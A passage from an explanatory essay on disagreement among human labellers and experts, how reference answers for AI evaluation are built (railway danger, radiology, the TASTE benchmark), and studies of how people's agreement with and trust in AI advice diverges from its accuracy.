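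It is hard to tell which scenes these are. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* warns against circular reasoning, in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then use its subjectivity to explain the disagreement. It also suggests looking at each person's answers separately. Someone may answer a subjective question the same way every time, whereas ambiguity tends to make even one person's answers vary.

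### A personal true answer, with error on top

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build these possibilities into a statistical model. They borrow from survey research, which treats an answer as a true value plus error. If someone watched three hours of television a day but reports two hours one time and four another, the true value is three both times and only the error has changed.

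For labels, Chew and colleagues allow each person to have their own true value:

*μᵢⱼ* = *μⱼ* + *δᵢⱼ*

Here *μⱼ* is the shared interpretation of picture *j*, and *δᵢⱼ* is person *i*'s stable departure from it. If *δᵢⱼ* is zero for everyone, there is a single true answer. The answer that a person gives on a particular occasion also depends on three kinds of error:

- *βⱼ*, the difficulty of the picture, such as poor light that affects everyone
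- *ρᵢ*, the person's lasting habits, such as overlooking small figures
- *σᵢⱼₜ*, a momentary lapse on occasion *t*, such as pressing the wrong button

(The sum is not ordinary arithmetic on labels. It describes how strongly a person leans towards an answer, which the model then converts into a probability of giving it.)

This refines the idea of using each participant's own answer by allowing participants to be wrong by their own standards. David's "not dangerous" would reflect his personal true answer, since he would defend it on reflection. Someone who gave the same answer because they missed an oncoming train in the background would withdraw it once they saw the train.

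Chew and colleagues tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed all the answers and explanations without knowing who had written them. If someone rejected their own earlier answer, it counted as an error by that person's own standard.

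Whether errors varied more between items or between people depended on the standard. Error rates judged against the consensus varied more between items than between people (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale), but those judged against each person's later review varied much more between people (1.19) than between items (0.05). Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of answers that departed from the consensus, but about a third lower odds of people rejecting their own answers. People apparently found their answers to ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. The ninefold figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the pattern of answers.

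Chew and colleagues also modelled when people accepted one another's answers. The typical reviewer accepted them about 90% of the time. Each share below is one source's part of the total variance that the model assigned to the four sources.

| Source of variation in acceptance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How readily the reviewer accepted answers | 1.16 | 49% |
| The item | 0.94 | 40% |
| The particular pair of writer and reviewer | 0.23 | 10% |
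| Who wrote the answer | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that personal truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but the evidence is mixed. The largest source of disagreement may only be that some reviewers were habitually stricter than others, which doesn't mean they understood the sentences differently. Variation between particular pairs is a better sign that some people share an interpretation, but it was much smaller than the variation between items. With only four people, one unusual reviewer could also have a large effect. Chew and colleagues warn that such patterns do not prove that several answers are true, because they can also arise when two people rely on the same shortcut or have had the same training.

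### Tests for the source of a disagreement

A railway study could separate these sources of disagreement by showing people the same picture again, giving them the missing facts, and asking separately about the chance of harm and the threshold for calling it danger. Each source should produce a different pattern in the answers.

| Source of disagreement | Same picture after a delay | With the train's speed and what the walker has seen | Chance and threshold |
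|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary lapses | Answers often change | Lapses continue | The numbers may contradict the answer |
| Different assumptions | Answers mostly stay the same | Participants agree | Chances differ at first, then converge |
| Different thresholds | Answers stay the same | Disagreement continues if the chance lies between the thresholds | Same chance, different thresholds |
| No clear threshold | Answers change in borderline scenes | Answers still change if the scene remains borderline | Participants can give only a rough range for the threshold |
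| Lasting errors, such as overlooking a train | Answers stay the same | Participants correct themselves if the facts reveal the error | The chance is wrong until then |

Showing the same people a picture twice reveals how much of the split in their answers is momentary. Suppose 80% of answers in a large group are "dangerous". If everyone had a fixed view, nobody would change their answer. If everyone had an 80% probability of answering "dangerous" each time, 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% would change theirs. If 8% changed their answer, momentary variation would therefore account for a quarter of the spread and lasting differences for the rest. The gap between showings has to be long enough for participants to forget their first answer. Müller's concept-image study doesn't allow this test, because every trial used a different picture.

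To test for different assumptions, researchers could tell all participants the train's speed, then tell half that the walker had seen the train and half that the walker had not. If Anna and Ben were in the same half, they would now agree. But agreement after new information does not prove that people had made different assumptions. Clara and David disagree only when they estimate the chance to be at least 0.05 and less than 0.10. If the new information moved their estimate from 0.08 to 0.02 or 0.30, they would also agree, even though their thresholds had not changed. Researchers therefore need to ask participants to estimate the chance before and after giving them the facts.

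The questions could be "Out of 100 people in this position, how many would the train hit?" and "How many would it take for you to call the position dangerous?" *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* cautions that people are not naturally equipped to give labels in this form. As a check, researchers could describe positions with stated chances from 1 in 100 to 40 in 100 and see at what chance each participant starts answering "dangerous". If a participant's estimate is above their threshold but they still answer "not dangerous", they may have pressed the wrong button or been thinking about whether the walker had the situation under control.

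Some participants may still estimate different probabilities when they have the same facts. A believer in subjective probability could accept both estimates, but records of similar cases might show that one was much closer to the truth. The estimates could also differ by experience, with railway workers giving one and everyone else another. Chew and colleagues point out that differences in expertise can split specialists and novices into separate groups even if there is only one true answer.

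## Whether experts can supply the correct answer

If specialists and laypeople disagree about the walker on the track, researchers could let the specialists decide. Train drivers know how long a train takes to stop and have seen how people behave near the tracks, so they can probably estimate the chance of a collision better than a student can. Researchers could then use the drivers' labels as the reference answers and still mark lay participants wrong, without having to define danger by a simple rule such as the train's profile.

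This works well when the experts agree. When they don't, researchers have to turn several opinions into one answer.

### What happens to experts who disagree

Suppose five drivers see the picture. Three call it "dangerous" and two call it "not dangerous".

| Procedure | Reference answer | What happens to the two dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one driver | "Dangerous" with a probability of 60%, depending on whom the researchers ask | Nobody finds out that the drivers disagree |
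| Majority vote | "Dangerous" | They lose, and the label does not show how close the vote was |
| Require 80% agreement | None | Their dissent removes the picture from the study |
| Let a senior expert decide (adjudication) | Whatever the senior expert chooses | They can still win if the senior expert sides with them |
| Discuss until everyone agrees | Whatever the group settles on | They persuade the others, change their minds or give in |

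Even a single expert may not give a consistent answer. Högberg and colleagues point out that radiologists disagree with one another, and that the same radiologist may assess an image differently the second time.

A majority vote gives some protection against individual slips. If each of three experts has an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

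0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

But if a picture misleads most experts, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Experts with the same training may also make the same mistake, and then extra votes add little.

Researchers can instead keep only the items that experts largely agree on. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, asked panels of at least three experts to pick the better of two designs, and required at least 60% agreement. How strict that limit is depends on how agreement is measured. When three experts split two to one, 67% of them support the winning answer, but only one of the three possible pairs (33%) agrees. With either measure, dropping disputed items makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the hard cases. A railway audit that dropped every disputed picture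 might never test the AI on the walker.

Discussion among experts can correct simple oversights, such as a train that one of them failed to notice. It can also let the most senior or confident speaker decide the answer. Researchers can reduce this risk by having experts answer alone, discuss the case, and then answer alone again without having to agree. They can then compare the two sets of answers to see who changed their mind.

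### What train drivers consider

Müller and Schmidt (2024), in *Beyond object identification*, interviewed 33 train drivers with an average of almost 20 years' experience. The drivers looked at 15 still pictures taken from a train's perspective. They rated the danger in each from 1 to 10, explained the rating, and described what would make the situation less or more dangerous. These are some of the average ratings:

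| Picture | Average danger |
|---|---|
| Fallen tree on the tracks | 8.1 |
| Pram on the tracks | 8.0 |
| Person walking between the rails towards the train | 7.9 |
| Child and parent walking next to the tracks in the rain | 7.6 |
| Track worker walking between two tracks | 4.4 |
| Several people on a platform, all behind the safety line | 1.9 |

The 7.9 does not prove that "dangerous" is the correct answer for the walker. Müller and Schmidt used the ratings only for a rough comparison of the pictures and did not analyse them. Collision risk depends on facts that a still picture can't show, such as the train's speed, so a picture could receive any rating from 1 to 10 depending on what a driver assumed. Müller and Schmidt deliberately chose still pictures to get drivers to name the missing information.

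The drivers also rated how ambiguous each situation was, but these ratings were impossible to interpret because some drivers rated whether they knew what was happening, others rated whether they knew how to react, and many switched between the two. Experts, like laypeople, can therefore interpret the same question differently.

The drivers' explanations were more informative. Müller and Schmidt coded 11,741 statements, an average of 23.7 per driver and picture. About 40% were about people, 18.5% about objects and animals, and 13.6% about the operation of the train, especially its speed. When talking about people, drivers most often mentioned their identity, such as whether they were children or track workers (9.6% of all statements). Mental states came second (7.1%), slightly ahead of location (6.9%), movement (5.9%) and actions (5.2%).

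Statements about what somebody could perceive were most common for the walker and for the child next to the tracks. In both pictures, it was unclear whether the person could notice the train. The drivers knew from their expertise that this mattered, but they still could not determine it from the pictures.

The interviews also give a reason to doubt that a simple rule can define danger. Several drivers did not worry about a car on a level crossing, because they expected it to be gone by the time the train arrived. They worried more about a car approaching the tracks from several metres away. Some thought that a small yellow object on a rail might be a brake shoe, which could derail the train. Experienced drivers evidently do not equate danger with being inside the train's profile.

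### Do the drivers disagree about danger?

Müller and Schmidt report an average rating for each picture but not how much individual ratings varied. Their published results therefore do not establish that even train drivers differ greatly in which situations they consider dangerous, although Müller's later concept-image study cites these interviews as evidence that they do.

The averages are consistent with either agreement or disagreement among the drivers. The average of 7.9 for the walker could come from 30 ratings of 8 and three of 7, or from 19 ratings of 10 and 14 of 5. The average of 1.9 for the platform allows less disagreement. If all 33 drivers gave whole-number ratings, at most six can have rated it 6 or higher.

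Müller and Schmidt report that drivers reasoned differently. The number of statements ranged from 3 to 68 per picture. Some drivers concentrated on the operation of the train and others on the environment, and they sometimes disagreed about what a cue implied. But people can reason differently and still reach the same verdict. The number of statements was unrelated to years of experience (r = −0.028), so researchers who want the most thorough driver can't just pick the most experienced one.

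Müller and Schmidt have made their transcripts and data public, so other researchers may be able to calculate the spread. Even a wide spread would not prove that the drivers disagree about danger, because they may have assumed different speeds.

### Labels that leave out how experts work

Train drivers know much more about a scene at work than when they label a picture of it. Several said they would know the history of a tree leaning towards the tracks, and would not worry if it had leaned that way for months. One said he would usually know whether a passenger train was due, and so whether a person alone on a platform was likely to be waiting for it.

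Managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital had a similar problem with medical AI. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in 2019 observing how these managers evaluated five AI tools. The developers of all five reported high accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but all five performed poorly in the hospital's own trials. While looking for an explanation, the managers began to question the labels.

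One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in an atlas of reference images, but they use different atlases and methods. Their estimates vary, and the same radiologist may give a different estimate at another time. Further tests can do little to settle who is right. An AI that closely matches radiologists' estimates may therefore have learned one group's way of estimating bone age, which another hospital may not share.

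Another tool classified abnormal areas on mammograms as malignant or benign. Here doctors can later check the answer with a biopsy, which matters because US radiologists miss up to 12% of breast cancers on the first mammogram. Radiologists reduce this uncertainty by combining several sources of information and ordering more scans when necessary, whereas the tool analysed a single mammogram. Lebovitz and colleagues call the experts' conclusions "know-what" and their ways of reaching them "know-how". The labels contained only the conclusions, without the uncertainty behind them or the work experts do to reduce it.

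The study covers one hospital and tools from 2019, so it is weak evidence of how good medical AI is now. Differences between patients or scanners might also explain some of the poor results. But the measure is still flawed, because an AI's score goes up when it repeats the mistakes in its reference answers. Most of the managers practised radiology themselves and could compare the tools with their own clinical work, so their doubts were not a rejection of expertise.

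### An answer that is reliable in one setting

Högberg and colleagues cite the hospital study to argue more broadly that reference answers have only "situated reliability", meaning that they are reliable in a particular context. They describe a program that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its makers combined these into five broader types and retrained the program, accuracy rose to 92%. People choosing a landing site for a rover have to decide which differences in terrain they need to know about, because neither set of labels is right in itself.

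Ignoring the setting can have serious consequences. In another of their examples, researchers had processed a public collection of MRI scans without documenting how, which made the task artificially easy. Performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

The drivers' ratings are also specific to a setting. The picture of the walker shows a shunting yard, where workers sort and move trains, and the drivers associated shunting with lower risk. They might judge somebody in the same position on a fast main line quite differently. Researchers who reused the label for the main line would be applying the drivers' judgement to a situation the drivers hadn't been shown.

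Högberg and colleagues recommend creating several sets of reference answers and testing the AI against each. For a railway AI, one set could come from train drivers and another from track workers. If the AI passed on both sets, auditors would not need to choose between them. If it passed on only one, they would know that the result depended on whose judgement they trusted.

A critic could reply that a tumour is malignant or benign no matter who labels it. Högberg and colleagues can accept this, because their argument is about how people produce datasets, and the labels people produce can still be true or false. The argument gives researchers a reason to document where expert labels came from, but it doesn't show that all expert labels are equally good.

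### Researchers as judges of research

Sometimes no test like a biopsy is available to check the experts' answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It used the preferences of experienced researchers as reference answers because nobody can readily verify which of two proposals is better.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience evaluated them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores. They did not have to agree. Baig and colleagues then measured how often researchers' preferences matched those of the two colleagues in the other pair, where guessing would give about 50%:

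| Researchers' confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 53% | 49% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |

Discussion alone did not make researchers agree more with colleagues outside their pair. Agreement rose only among those who were strongly confident, to 68%, a figure based on about 60 comparisons. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57%, so talking seems to have raised agreement among the confident researchers more than averaging would have.

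Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, someone had misread the proposal, and in 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix both problems. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment might settle, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they gave different weight to a proposal's importance, feasibility and novelty, a kind of disagreement that more expertise would not necessarily remove.

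A commenter on the LessWrong forum's page about *TASTE* objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. They had 90 minutes of individual work and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals, which does average ten minutes each. Some of the disagreement might therefore disappear if the experts had more time.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Each label is the opinion of a single researcher, informed by a conversation with one colleague. One researcher supplied 38 of the labels and another supplied 27.

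### What a human score of 77% means

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Baig and colleagues estimated that experienced researchers would match 77%, based on the scores of people who had not discussed the proposals with the researcher behind the label.

The model's score of 60% is better judged against the typical researcher's 77% than against 100%, since researchers don't reach 100% either. Guessing gives 50%, so the model got (60 − 50) / (77 − 50) = 37% of the way from guessing to the typical researcher's score.

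It would be wrong, however, to treat 77% as the highest score an AI could deserve. The figure measures agreement between two fallible people. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that the label is right with probability *L*, and that another researcher is right with probability *R*. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

*LR* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *R*)

because they are either both right or both wrong. Several combinations give 77%:

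| Labels that are right (*L*) | Other researchers' accuracy (*R*) | Agreement | Score of a perfect AI | True accuracy of an AI that scores 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 100% | 77% | 77% | 69% |
| 87% | 87% | 77% | 87% | 64% |
| 95% | 80% | 77% | 95% | 61% |

A perfect AI would disagree with every wrong label, so its score would equal the share of labels that are right. That share is 77% only if the other researchers never make mistakes. The bottom row may be the most realistic, because the labels came from confident researchers while the comparison scores came from researchers with any level of confidence. But if experts share a misconception, they will agree on wrong answers, and the labels could be less accurate than any row shows.

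An AI could also score higher than a perfect judge by learning the labellers' habits. In the main test, Baig and colleagues asked the models to predict the score a particular, anonymous researcher gave. When they asked for the models' own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Predicting an expert's score is a different task from judging the proposal, even when both are graded against the same labels.

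On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' scores went against the label. To score 100%, an AI would have to side with one researcher against the others on all of these. Fable 5 matched nine of the 16 labels. If Baig and colleagues had reversed these labels, it would have matched seven, and its overall score would have fallen from 60% to 58%.

The size of the gap between the model and the researchers is uncertain. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, and the researchers' score depends on which pairs are counted. In a shorter account of the work, Baig and colleagues give the researchers 83% on a more common measure of agreement, but it requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, and they could apply it to only 50 pairs. Four proposals each appeared in ten pairs. Without those proposals, 52 pairs remain, on which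 researchers scored about 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, a gap of eight points instead of 17.

### Using experts without calling them correct

If experts' preferences partly reflect taste, researchers can report agreement with them without calling it accuracy. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) took this approach. It asked each of eight language models to choose what a research project should do next, then compared their choices with directions that human authors had proposed, without treating these as objectively correct.

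The models chose the same direction as the authors in 45.0% to 67.5% of cases. Trehan and Chopra distinguished "stable divergence", in which a model consistently preferred another direction (15.0% to 36.2% of cases), from "unstable choice", in which it kept changing its choice. An accuracy score would count both as errors, although stable divergence may reflect a different view of what matters rather than the lack of a settled preference.

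Railway researchers could similarly report how often an AI agrees with train drivers and how often the drivers agree with one another. In a safety audit, somebody must also decide whether the AI passes. Drivers are well placed to estimate the chance of a collision, but their experience doesn't settle how high that chance must be to count as danger.

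## How closely agreement with an AI follows its accuracy

Researchers could avoid much of the dispute about the correct answer if people's agreement with an AI closely followed its accuracy. They could ask participants whether each decision was correct and use the share of "yes" answers, the AI's perceived accuracy, to estimate its true accuracy, without a panel of train drivers or a rule about the train's profile. But if agreement often differs from accuracy, perceived accuracy can help explain how people rate an AI without showing how good the AI is.

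Testing how closely agreement with an AI follows its accuracy requires tasks with a known answer, such as comparing numbers of dots, solving physics problems or telling true statements from lies. Judgements of danger can't be used, because people dispute the answers researchers would need to measure the AI's accuracy.

### When agreement is a guide to accuracy

Suppose a participant in a yes-or-no task calls an AI's decision correct whenever it matches their own answer. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a participant who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate AI in 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of cases and with a 60% accurate AI in 54%. Agreement ranks the AIs correctly, but it makes both look less accurate than they are and shrinks the 20-point gap between them to eight points. The gap is 16 points for a participant who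 is right 90% of the time and zero for one who is guessing.

Agreement can fail completely as a measure of accuracy if the AI's mistakes are not independent of the participant's. For example, both may overlook small figures in poor light. The participant will then accept the AI's mistakes, and the AI will seem more accurate than an equally accurate AI that makes different mistakes.

In the next table, a participant judges 100 decisions by each of two AIs. The participant's own answers are right for 70 of the items and wrong for 30.

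| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the participant's right answers | 65 of 70 | 55 of 70 |
| Agrees with the participant's wrong answers | 15 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| *Perceived accuracy* | *80%* | *80%* |
| Disagrees with the participant's wrong answers, and so is right | 15 | 5 |
| *True accuracy* | *65 + 15 = 80%* | *55 + 5 = 60%* |
| *False trust* | *15 / 80 = 19%* | *25 / 80 = 31%* |

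The participant accepts 80 decisions from each AI, so they would have no reason to prefer either. But B makes twice as many errors as A. B looks just as good because it shares most of the participant's mistakes, while A is often right where the participant is wrong, and the participant rejects those decisions.

### Whom people trust when nobody tells them the answer

The profiles of A and B come from an experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019). They studied how people learn whom to trust without finding out who was right, so they varied an adviser's agreement and accuracy independently. Participants saw the advisers as photographs of women and heard recorded voices, and were not told they were hearing from an AI.

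The 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and had to say which box held more. A program adjusted the difficulty to keep each person right about 70% of the time. Participants gave an answer and their confidence in it, heard an adviser say something like "I think it was on the left", and then gave a final answer and confidence. There were four advisers, one for each combination of 80% or 60% accuracy with 80% or 60% agreement. Each adviser gave advice ten times in each of ten blocks, but Pescetelli and Yeung excluded the first two blocks from the analysis.

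Half the participants heard a beep whenever their final answer was wrong, which let them work out whether the adviser had been right. The other half got no feedback. After every second block, participants rated the advisers on qualities such as accuracy and trustworthiness, and Pescetelli and Yeung combined these ratings into one measure of trust. They also measured how much each piece of advice changed a participant's confidence.

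The table gives effect sizes as *generalised eta squared*, which is usually smaller than partial eta squared because its denominator also includes variance from lasting differences between people.

| | Effect of agreement | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, no feedback | 0.18 | Not significant |
| Stated trust, with feedback | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Change in confidence, no feedback | 0.06 | 0.02 |
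| Change in confidence, with feedback | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Without feedback, participants trusted the advisers who agreed with them and showed no sign of trusting the accurate ones more. The result was similar when Pescetelli and Yeung used only participants' answers about how accurate each adviser was. These participants had heard each adviser dozens of times, so this is strong evidence against using perceived accuracy in place of true accuracy.

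The same result supports sorting an AI's decisions by whether they match participants' own answers when the aim is to explain ratings. Agreement predicted trust even among participants who had feedback and could have ignored whether the AI agreed with them.

Without feedback, accurate advisers changed participants' confidence more than inaccurate ones did, although the effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.05). Participants may have picked up something about accuracy that they did not express in their ratings. The effect could also have arisen without their learning anything about the advisers, because accurate advisers disagreed more often when the participant was wrong, and people tend to be less sure of their wrong answers and so easier to sway. Pescetelli and Yeung recognised that uncertain trials could distort this measure, and in their next experiment they compared advisers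 only on trials where participants were moderately confident.

### How confidence can partly replace feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people use their own confidence as a rough substitute for feedback. If you are 90% sure of your answer and an adviser disagrees, you can estimate a 10% chance that the adviser is right. If you are only guessing, you learn nothing about the adviser from the disagreement. An adviser should therefore lose less of your trust by disagreeing when you are guessing than when you are sure.

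This can separate A from B. Suppose the participant is 90% sure about half of the 100 items and right on 45 of those 50, but guesses on the other half and gets 25 right. If each AI's chance of agreeing depends only on whether the participant is right, A will agree with about 44 of the confident answers and B with about 40. The participant can count each agreement on a confident answer as 0.9 of a correct decision, each disagreement as 0.1, and every decision on a guessed item as 0.5:

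- For A, the estimate is 44 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.5 = 65.2, or about 65%.
- For B, it is 40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.5 = 62%.

Counting agreement alone gives both AIs 80%. Using confidence correctly puts A ahead, but only by three points when the true gap is 20.

The method also depends on people being less confident when they are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung give the example of someone at a blind tasting who is certain the wine is expensive. If it is cheap, the taster may dismiss a brilliant sommelier who says so as a novice. An auditor who was certain everyone beside the track was safe could dismiss a good AI in the same way.

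In a further experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether participants' confidence affects their trust in advisers who are equally accurate and agree with them equally often. Three advisers were each right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. One agreed more often with right answers that the participant was sure of, another agreed more often with right answers that the participant was unsure of, and the third agreed regardless of the participant's confidence at the same rate. The 23 participants who received no feedback most trusted the adviser who supported their confident answers. They trusted that adviser significantly more than the neutral one, but not clearly more than the one who supported their unsure answers (p = 0.07). Participants who received feedback most trusted the adviser who supported their unsure answers, perhaps because this advice was more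 useful to them.

People can better tell which advisers are more accurate when the advisers make independent mistakes. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, advisers' mistakes were independent, and participants overall trusted advisers who were 80% accurate more than those who were 60% accurate. This difference did not depend significantly on whether participants received feedback, but among those who received none, the effect on trust was not significant when tested alone (p = 0.07).

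In later experiments reported in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, participants got to know advisers and then chose which to hear from. Without feedback, they preferred both accurate advisers and agreeing ones in a task with dots, but only agreeing ones in a task with dates. When they had to choose between an accurate adviser and an agreeing one, they had no clear preference without feedback, but overwhelmingly chose the accurate one with feedback.

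### Conversations with an AI that is always wrong

Feedback seems to matter just as much when the adviser is an AI that can argue for its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

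When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Jones and colleagues did not find a reliable difference between these two rates, so the result shows that participants did not notice which chatbot was giving bad advice, rather than that they preferred it.

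The difficulty of the questions may help to explain this. When 90 students tried them in an earlier test, they got 47% right on average. Someone with that score would at first agree with 47% of the answers from an AI that was always right, and with 53% from an AI that was always wrong. They would therefore learn almost nothing about the AI's accuracy by comparing its answers with their own. Confidence helped a little. The chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but only if participants had been very confident in their original answer. Participants also had only five conversations in which to learn. People who use the same assistant for months might do better if they sometimes find out whether it was right.

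### Explanations and false trust

An AI's explanation might help people notice its errors, and their agreement would then follow its accuracy more closely. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested this with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they knew enough to understand an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

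The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Every participant judged eight answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. One group of 25 people saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. Other AI models wrote the summaries and arguments.

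| Shown with the answer | Judged correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

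The AI's true accuracy was 50% in every group, but its perceived accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 66.0%. Someone comparing only the perceived figures would conclude that the AI was more accurate when its answers came with arguments.

Groups with equal perceived accuracy could also differ in how well they judged the answers. Participants who saw only the answer and those who saw arguments on both sides each accepted 57.3% of answers, but false trust was 47.3% in one group and 40.9% in the other. Since half the answers were wrong, accepting them at random would have given a false trust rate of 50%, so even the best group did not do much better than chance.

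The paper concludes that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", but its figures only partly support this. The argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the paper attributes to their limited knowledge of the subjects.

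Arguments on both sides were the only addition that noticeably reduced false trust, meaning acceptance of wrong answers. This result is promising but uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. A gap of seven points could easily be due to chance, and the paper gives no significance tests for these comparisons.

Participants' own knowledge seems to have mattered more. Among those who saw only the answer, false trust was 29.2% when they said they knew the solution and 54.3% when they said they couldn't solve the problem. The formula for agreement predicts this, because people need to be somewhat accurate themselves before their agreement can show how accurate an AI is.

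Participants accepted more of the AI's answers when they found its reasoning helpful, but judged those answers less accurately. When they said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and their judgements were right 55.8% of the time. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time.

False trust also depends on how often the AI is right, so researchers can't compare it directly between AIs of different accuracy. Suppose people accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as they did with the full reasoning, but the AI is right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, they would accept 67.5 right ones and 5.4 wrong ones. False trust would fall from 41.9% to 7.4%, even though people would be no better at spotting errors.

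### When a text explanation changes people's minds

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, then showed them an AI's prediction and asked for a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy. Some saw no explanation of the AI's prediction, while others saw the important facts highlighted, a bar chart or a text.

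When the AI contradicted their first choice, participants switched to its answer at these rates:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, prior experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Text explanation, no prior experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |

Text explanations were very persuasive to people without AI experience but barely helped them tell right advice from wrong. Their agreement after seeing the AI's answer was only weakly related to whether that answer was correct.

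Participants' overall accuracy still rose with the AI's help, from 65.5% to 72.3%, close to the AI's own 73%. People can gain from following an AI that is usually right even if they can't spot its errors, so better results don't prove that they are checking it well.

Something other than the content of the explanations may have persuaded people. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion before making a final choice. Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw it did not follow it. But the AI agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. They might have read more carefully if the AI had contradicted them.

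The figures of 76.7% and 73.3% are tentative. Only 74 people saw text explanations, and only some of them had no AI experience. Spillner and colleagues found the pattern while exploring data they had collected for another purpose, and they did not test the difference between these two rates. They did find that AI experience significantly weakened the effect of text explanations on switching.

### Rejecting an AI's accusations

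People can also agree with an AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to decide whether written statements about events such as a car accident or an operation were true or lies. The statements came with the judgement of a simulated lie detector. Participants learned that the detector was either 89% or 54% accurate, which was roughly its actual accuracy in the experiment.

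The detector rated each statement on a scale from a confident "lie" to a confident "true", converted here to run from 0 to 100, and participants gave their own judgement on the same scale. When the detector called a statement a lie, participants moved an average of 19.4 points towards "true". When it called a statement true, they moved only 5.3 points towards "lie". The more confident the detector was that a statement was a lie, the further participants moved from its rating.

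Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who avoids extreme answers will be further from a confident judgement than from a less confident one, whatever they think of the detector. But that should affect judgements of lying and of honesty equally, and the overall distance from the detector grew significantly with its confidence only when it judged that someone was lying. Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants assumed people are usually honest and were reluctant to make a false accusation. Participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also disagreed with it more.

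Their doubts made the results worse. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement would be rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, where guessing gives 0.5. The better detector scored 0.90, but the people using it scored 0.76. The poor detector scored 0.54 and the people using it 0.57, which was not a significant difference. Measuring the better detector by how much people agreed with it would have underestimated its accuracy, especially when it labelled a statement a lie.

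How harmful a mistake would be can therefore affect agreement separately from accuracy. This may also be true for railway AI, though not necessarily in the same direction. People might accept a warning that a scene is dangerous more readily than an accusation of lying, because the warning may protect someone while the accusation can harm the person accused.
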